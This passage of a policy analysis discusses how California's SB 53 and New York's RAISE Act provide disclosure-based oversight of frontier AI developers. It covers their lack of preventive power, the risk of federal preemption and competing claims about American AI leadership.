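| Power to prevent | None | Orders to stop training, testing or release |

The laws do the most for public information, since anyone can compare a large developer's published policy with its test summaries. But the public learns little about incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law.

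In the Hugging Face incident, SB 53 added little oversight in any of these senses. The two companies disclosed the attack though the act didn't require it, and California sued under older laws. The attorney general uncovered much, including dozens of undisclosed incidents, using general investigative powers that California had long before SB 53.

An active state attorney general maintained some oversight in 2026, and the new safety law played a small part. This supports a somewhat different federalism argument from the usual one. A state without any AI statute might have been able to bring a similar case if it had a broad consumer protection law, a connection to the company and enough lawyers.

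The lack of preventive power matters most when a company's judgment is the only safeguard. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organizations. CSIS writes that "no authority could have compelled that decision", and that another company might have chosen differently. The export directive in June shows that the federal government could restrict who used a model, but it didn't give California or New York a way to do so.

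Defenders of disclosure reply that approving a model before release isn't enough either. CSIS quotes Aalok Mehta, one of its own researchers, who says that licensing or testing in advance "can only be part of the story", because governments also have to watch what happens afterward. SB 53's continuing duties suit that purpose. A good system would therefore include disclosure, but a state that only receives documents still can't stop a release.

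New York may try to go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority over model development and potentially limit how much computing power companies use. A computing limit would give the state real power to prevent harm, but it would also strengthen Thierer's objection, since New York would be deciding how powerful a model people in other states could have.

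### How easily Congress could end the laws

Congress could override both acts with a single statute, so the oversight they provide will last only while Washington disagrees about doing so. The laws have some protection against executive action. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, a leaked draft of Trump's December 2025 order cited SB 53 as an example of a burdensome state law, but the final version didn't mention it. They also think the Federal Communications Commission, which the order told to consider a national disclosure standard, probably lacks authority to override state AI laws.

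The acts have another defense against implied preemption, in which a court decides that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress didn't say so. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the states' provisions for accepting federal standards make such a ruling less likely by reducing conflict between state and federal rules. Illinois extends its provision beyond incident reports to its framework and audit requirements. None of these provisions would help if Congress expressly overrode the state laws.

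Some of the laws' corporate supporters want Congress to preempt them eventually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would write the state rules into federal law and then preempt the states. If Congress kept the duties and enforced them, the state laws would end but the oversight would continue, perhaps with more expert staff. State laws can keep oversight going if Congress does nothing, but not if Congress preempts them without replacing them.

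### Claims about American leadership

People who want the United States to lead in AI often argue that this would be safer than the alternatives. Lehane writes of a "US-led global framework" built on democratic values, and says democratic governments, not laboratories alone, should make the critical decisions about AI. He also cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's proposal for an American-led international forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries that follow them.

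SB 53 and the RAISE Act help this case in one respect, because they give the United States binding safety rules for frontier AI. California's rules are already in force on paper, and New York's begin in January. Elected legislatures passed both laws, and a company can't opt out of them as it could from a voluntary pledge.

The two laws fall well short of what Lehane describes, though. They give elected officials some power to hold companies to honesty, but the companies still make the critical decisions, such as whether to release a model.

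The two state laws are also little evidence of federal caution, since the federal government has tried to discourage them. The Trump administration has spent much of its effort on AI law trying to limit what states can do, and its own safety agreements with companies are mostly voluntary. CSIS does see some movement toward federal oversight since Mythos, and the export directive was binding. But the directive controlled who could use two models and didn't require Anthropic to develop them more safely.

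CSIS found that the European Union's regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The European definition of a serious incident includes a serious cybersecurity breach, which the code of practice requires companies to report within five days. If those rules apply to models still in testing, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit them much better than it fits SB 53.

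Showing that American leadership is safer than Chinese leadership would require a comparison with China's rules and how officials enforce them. CSIS compares American state bills with European rules and voluntary commitments, but not with China's rules. Thierer argues for an American lead mainly on grounds of economic growth and national security, and he wants Congress to remove state rules on frontier models to help secure it. He sees SB 53 as an obstacle to American leadership, whereas Lehane sees it as part of what would make that leadership trustworthy.
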